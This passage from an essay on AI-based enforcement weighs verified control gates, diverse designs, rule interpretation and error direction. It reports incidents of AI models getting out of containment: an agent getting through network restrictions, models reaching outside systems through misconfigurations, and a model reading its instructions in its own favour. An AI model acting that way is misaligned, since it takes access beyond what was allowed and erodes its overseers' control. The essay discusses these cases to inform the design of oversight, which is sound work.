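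Designers may never be able to prove much about what a superintelligence might do, but they could more easily prove something about a simple gate between the AI and its weapons. Suppose the gate accepts only one command, to close a laboratory. It rejects the command for any building that is not on a public list of laboratories, and it allows ten closures a month. The proof holds however clever or badly motivated the AI is, because it concerns only the gate. An enforcer behind this gate could not gradually take up censorship or tax collection, since the gate has no command for either. But the cap would also slow legitimate enforcement. If an attacker set up fifty secret laboratories and the authorities found and listed them all, forty would still be open at the end of the first month.

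A proof also covers only what people thought to describe, and several of the failures in 2026 began elsewhere. Even a perfectly verified control doesn't help if somebody has left another way out. An OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. Claude models gained access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own evaluations because a misconfiguration had left an outside test environment connected to the internet. Help Net Security reports that even AISI's hardened network contained a router mistake that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

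Founders might guard against a hidden flaw by using many designs, as Forethought suggests for its probes. If 100 regions share one design with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, there is a 1% chance that all 100 enforcers fail. With 100 independent designs, each with the same 1% chance, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Using many designs makes it far less likely that every enforcer fails, but the average number of failures is one in both cases.

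Fully independent designs are hard to achieve because the teams might buy the same chips, hire people who trained together, or use the same AI to write their code. Suppose half of each design's 1% risk comes from something that all the designs share. All 100 then have a 0.5% chance of failing at once, and the chance that at least one fails drops to about 40%. Isolated failures become less common, but a general collapse, which the founders thought they had ruled out, becomes a real possibility. All the designs would also share any mistake in the specification, so each team could prove that its enforcer meets the specification even though the enforcer obeys the wrong rule.

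Verification also does not prevent a lawful change to the mandate. If one of de Jasay's coalitions lawfully amends the specification, engineers can prove that the enforcer meets the new version, and an AI that refuses unlawful orders will have no reason to refuse orders that follow it.

### Who decides what the rules mean

The specification also has to define words such as "invasion" and "coercion", and no definition will settle every case in advance. *No Mods, No Masters* (Sobel and Grimmelmann, 2025) examines a long series of attempts to avoid this problem online. The people it calls cyberlibertarians wanted digital communities free from the state and every other kind of human control. Many hoped to replace moderators' judgement with rules written into unchangeable code.

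Sobel and Grimmelmann think this can't work. They argue that moderation is mostly a way of settling a community's own disputes, and that only a bureaucracy can settle disputes in large numbers. Online communities past a moderate size, they write, tend to develop one whether or not anybody wanted it. They also look at offline experiments, including micronations and floating settlements at sea, which resemble Alexander's islands. These projects generally tried to design governments without politics, but their members had political disagreements, which put the projects under pressure to adopt the bureaucratic methods they had set out to escape.

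AISI's tests suggest that at least part of this argument applies to an AI enforcer. When GPT-6 Astra treated an action as allowed because nobody had expressly forbidden it, it interpreted its instructions in its own favour. Brutus expected Congress to read "necessary and proper" similarly. The large fall in attacks after AISI closed the list shows that careful drafting helps a lot. But a closed list works best when everyone can tell whether something is on it, and it is easier to tell whether a computer is named on a list than whether an act counts as "coercion".

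The argument about bureaucracy depends on the number of disputes, and some ground rules create far more than others. Armies seldom cross borders, so a small court could hear every case about conquest. A rule guaranteeing free exit would produce many more cases. If one person in 4,000 complained each year that their community would not let them leave, eight billion people would file two million cases a year, many of them about debts, children or threats made in private. An enforcer that took all of these seriously would need something like a bureaucracy, even if its list of rules were short.

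That bureaucracy need not consist of people. Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, distinguishes deterministic procedures, which always give the same result from the same inputs, from nondeterministic ones such as a judge's decision. He thinks any working government mixes the two. He used to believe online communities needed deterministic software at the base, because otherwise power would go to the people who knew how to run the servers. But people found ways to obey the software's rules while violating their spirit, and complicated systems again favoured experts. He now thinks, reluctantly, that an AI agent might do better by reading a community's constitution, written in plain language, and carrying it out as well as it can.

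If Schneider is right, machines could take over most of the discretion that Sobel and Grimmelmann expect people to keep. The discretion would still exist, though, and whoever trained the agent would influence every ruling it made. Schneider warns that today's leading models carry biases from their training data and design. His proposal is fairly safe for a group chat, because a supermajority could override the agent and the platform hosting the chat could impose its own rules. Nobody has that kind of power over a dominant enforcer unless its makers build it in, which again means relying on keyholders, timers and gates.

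Founders can at least choose which way the enforcer should err. They could tell it to treat doubtful cases as outside its mandate and leave them to the communities or a human court. It would then have much less room to widen its mandate through interpretation. In disputes over exit, some people who should have gone free would stay trapped. With the worst weapons, the harm from erring this way may be too great. If the evidence gives a 30% chance that a laboratory is about to release a plague, an enforcer that waits for certainty will fail to stop a real release in three of every ten such cases.
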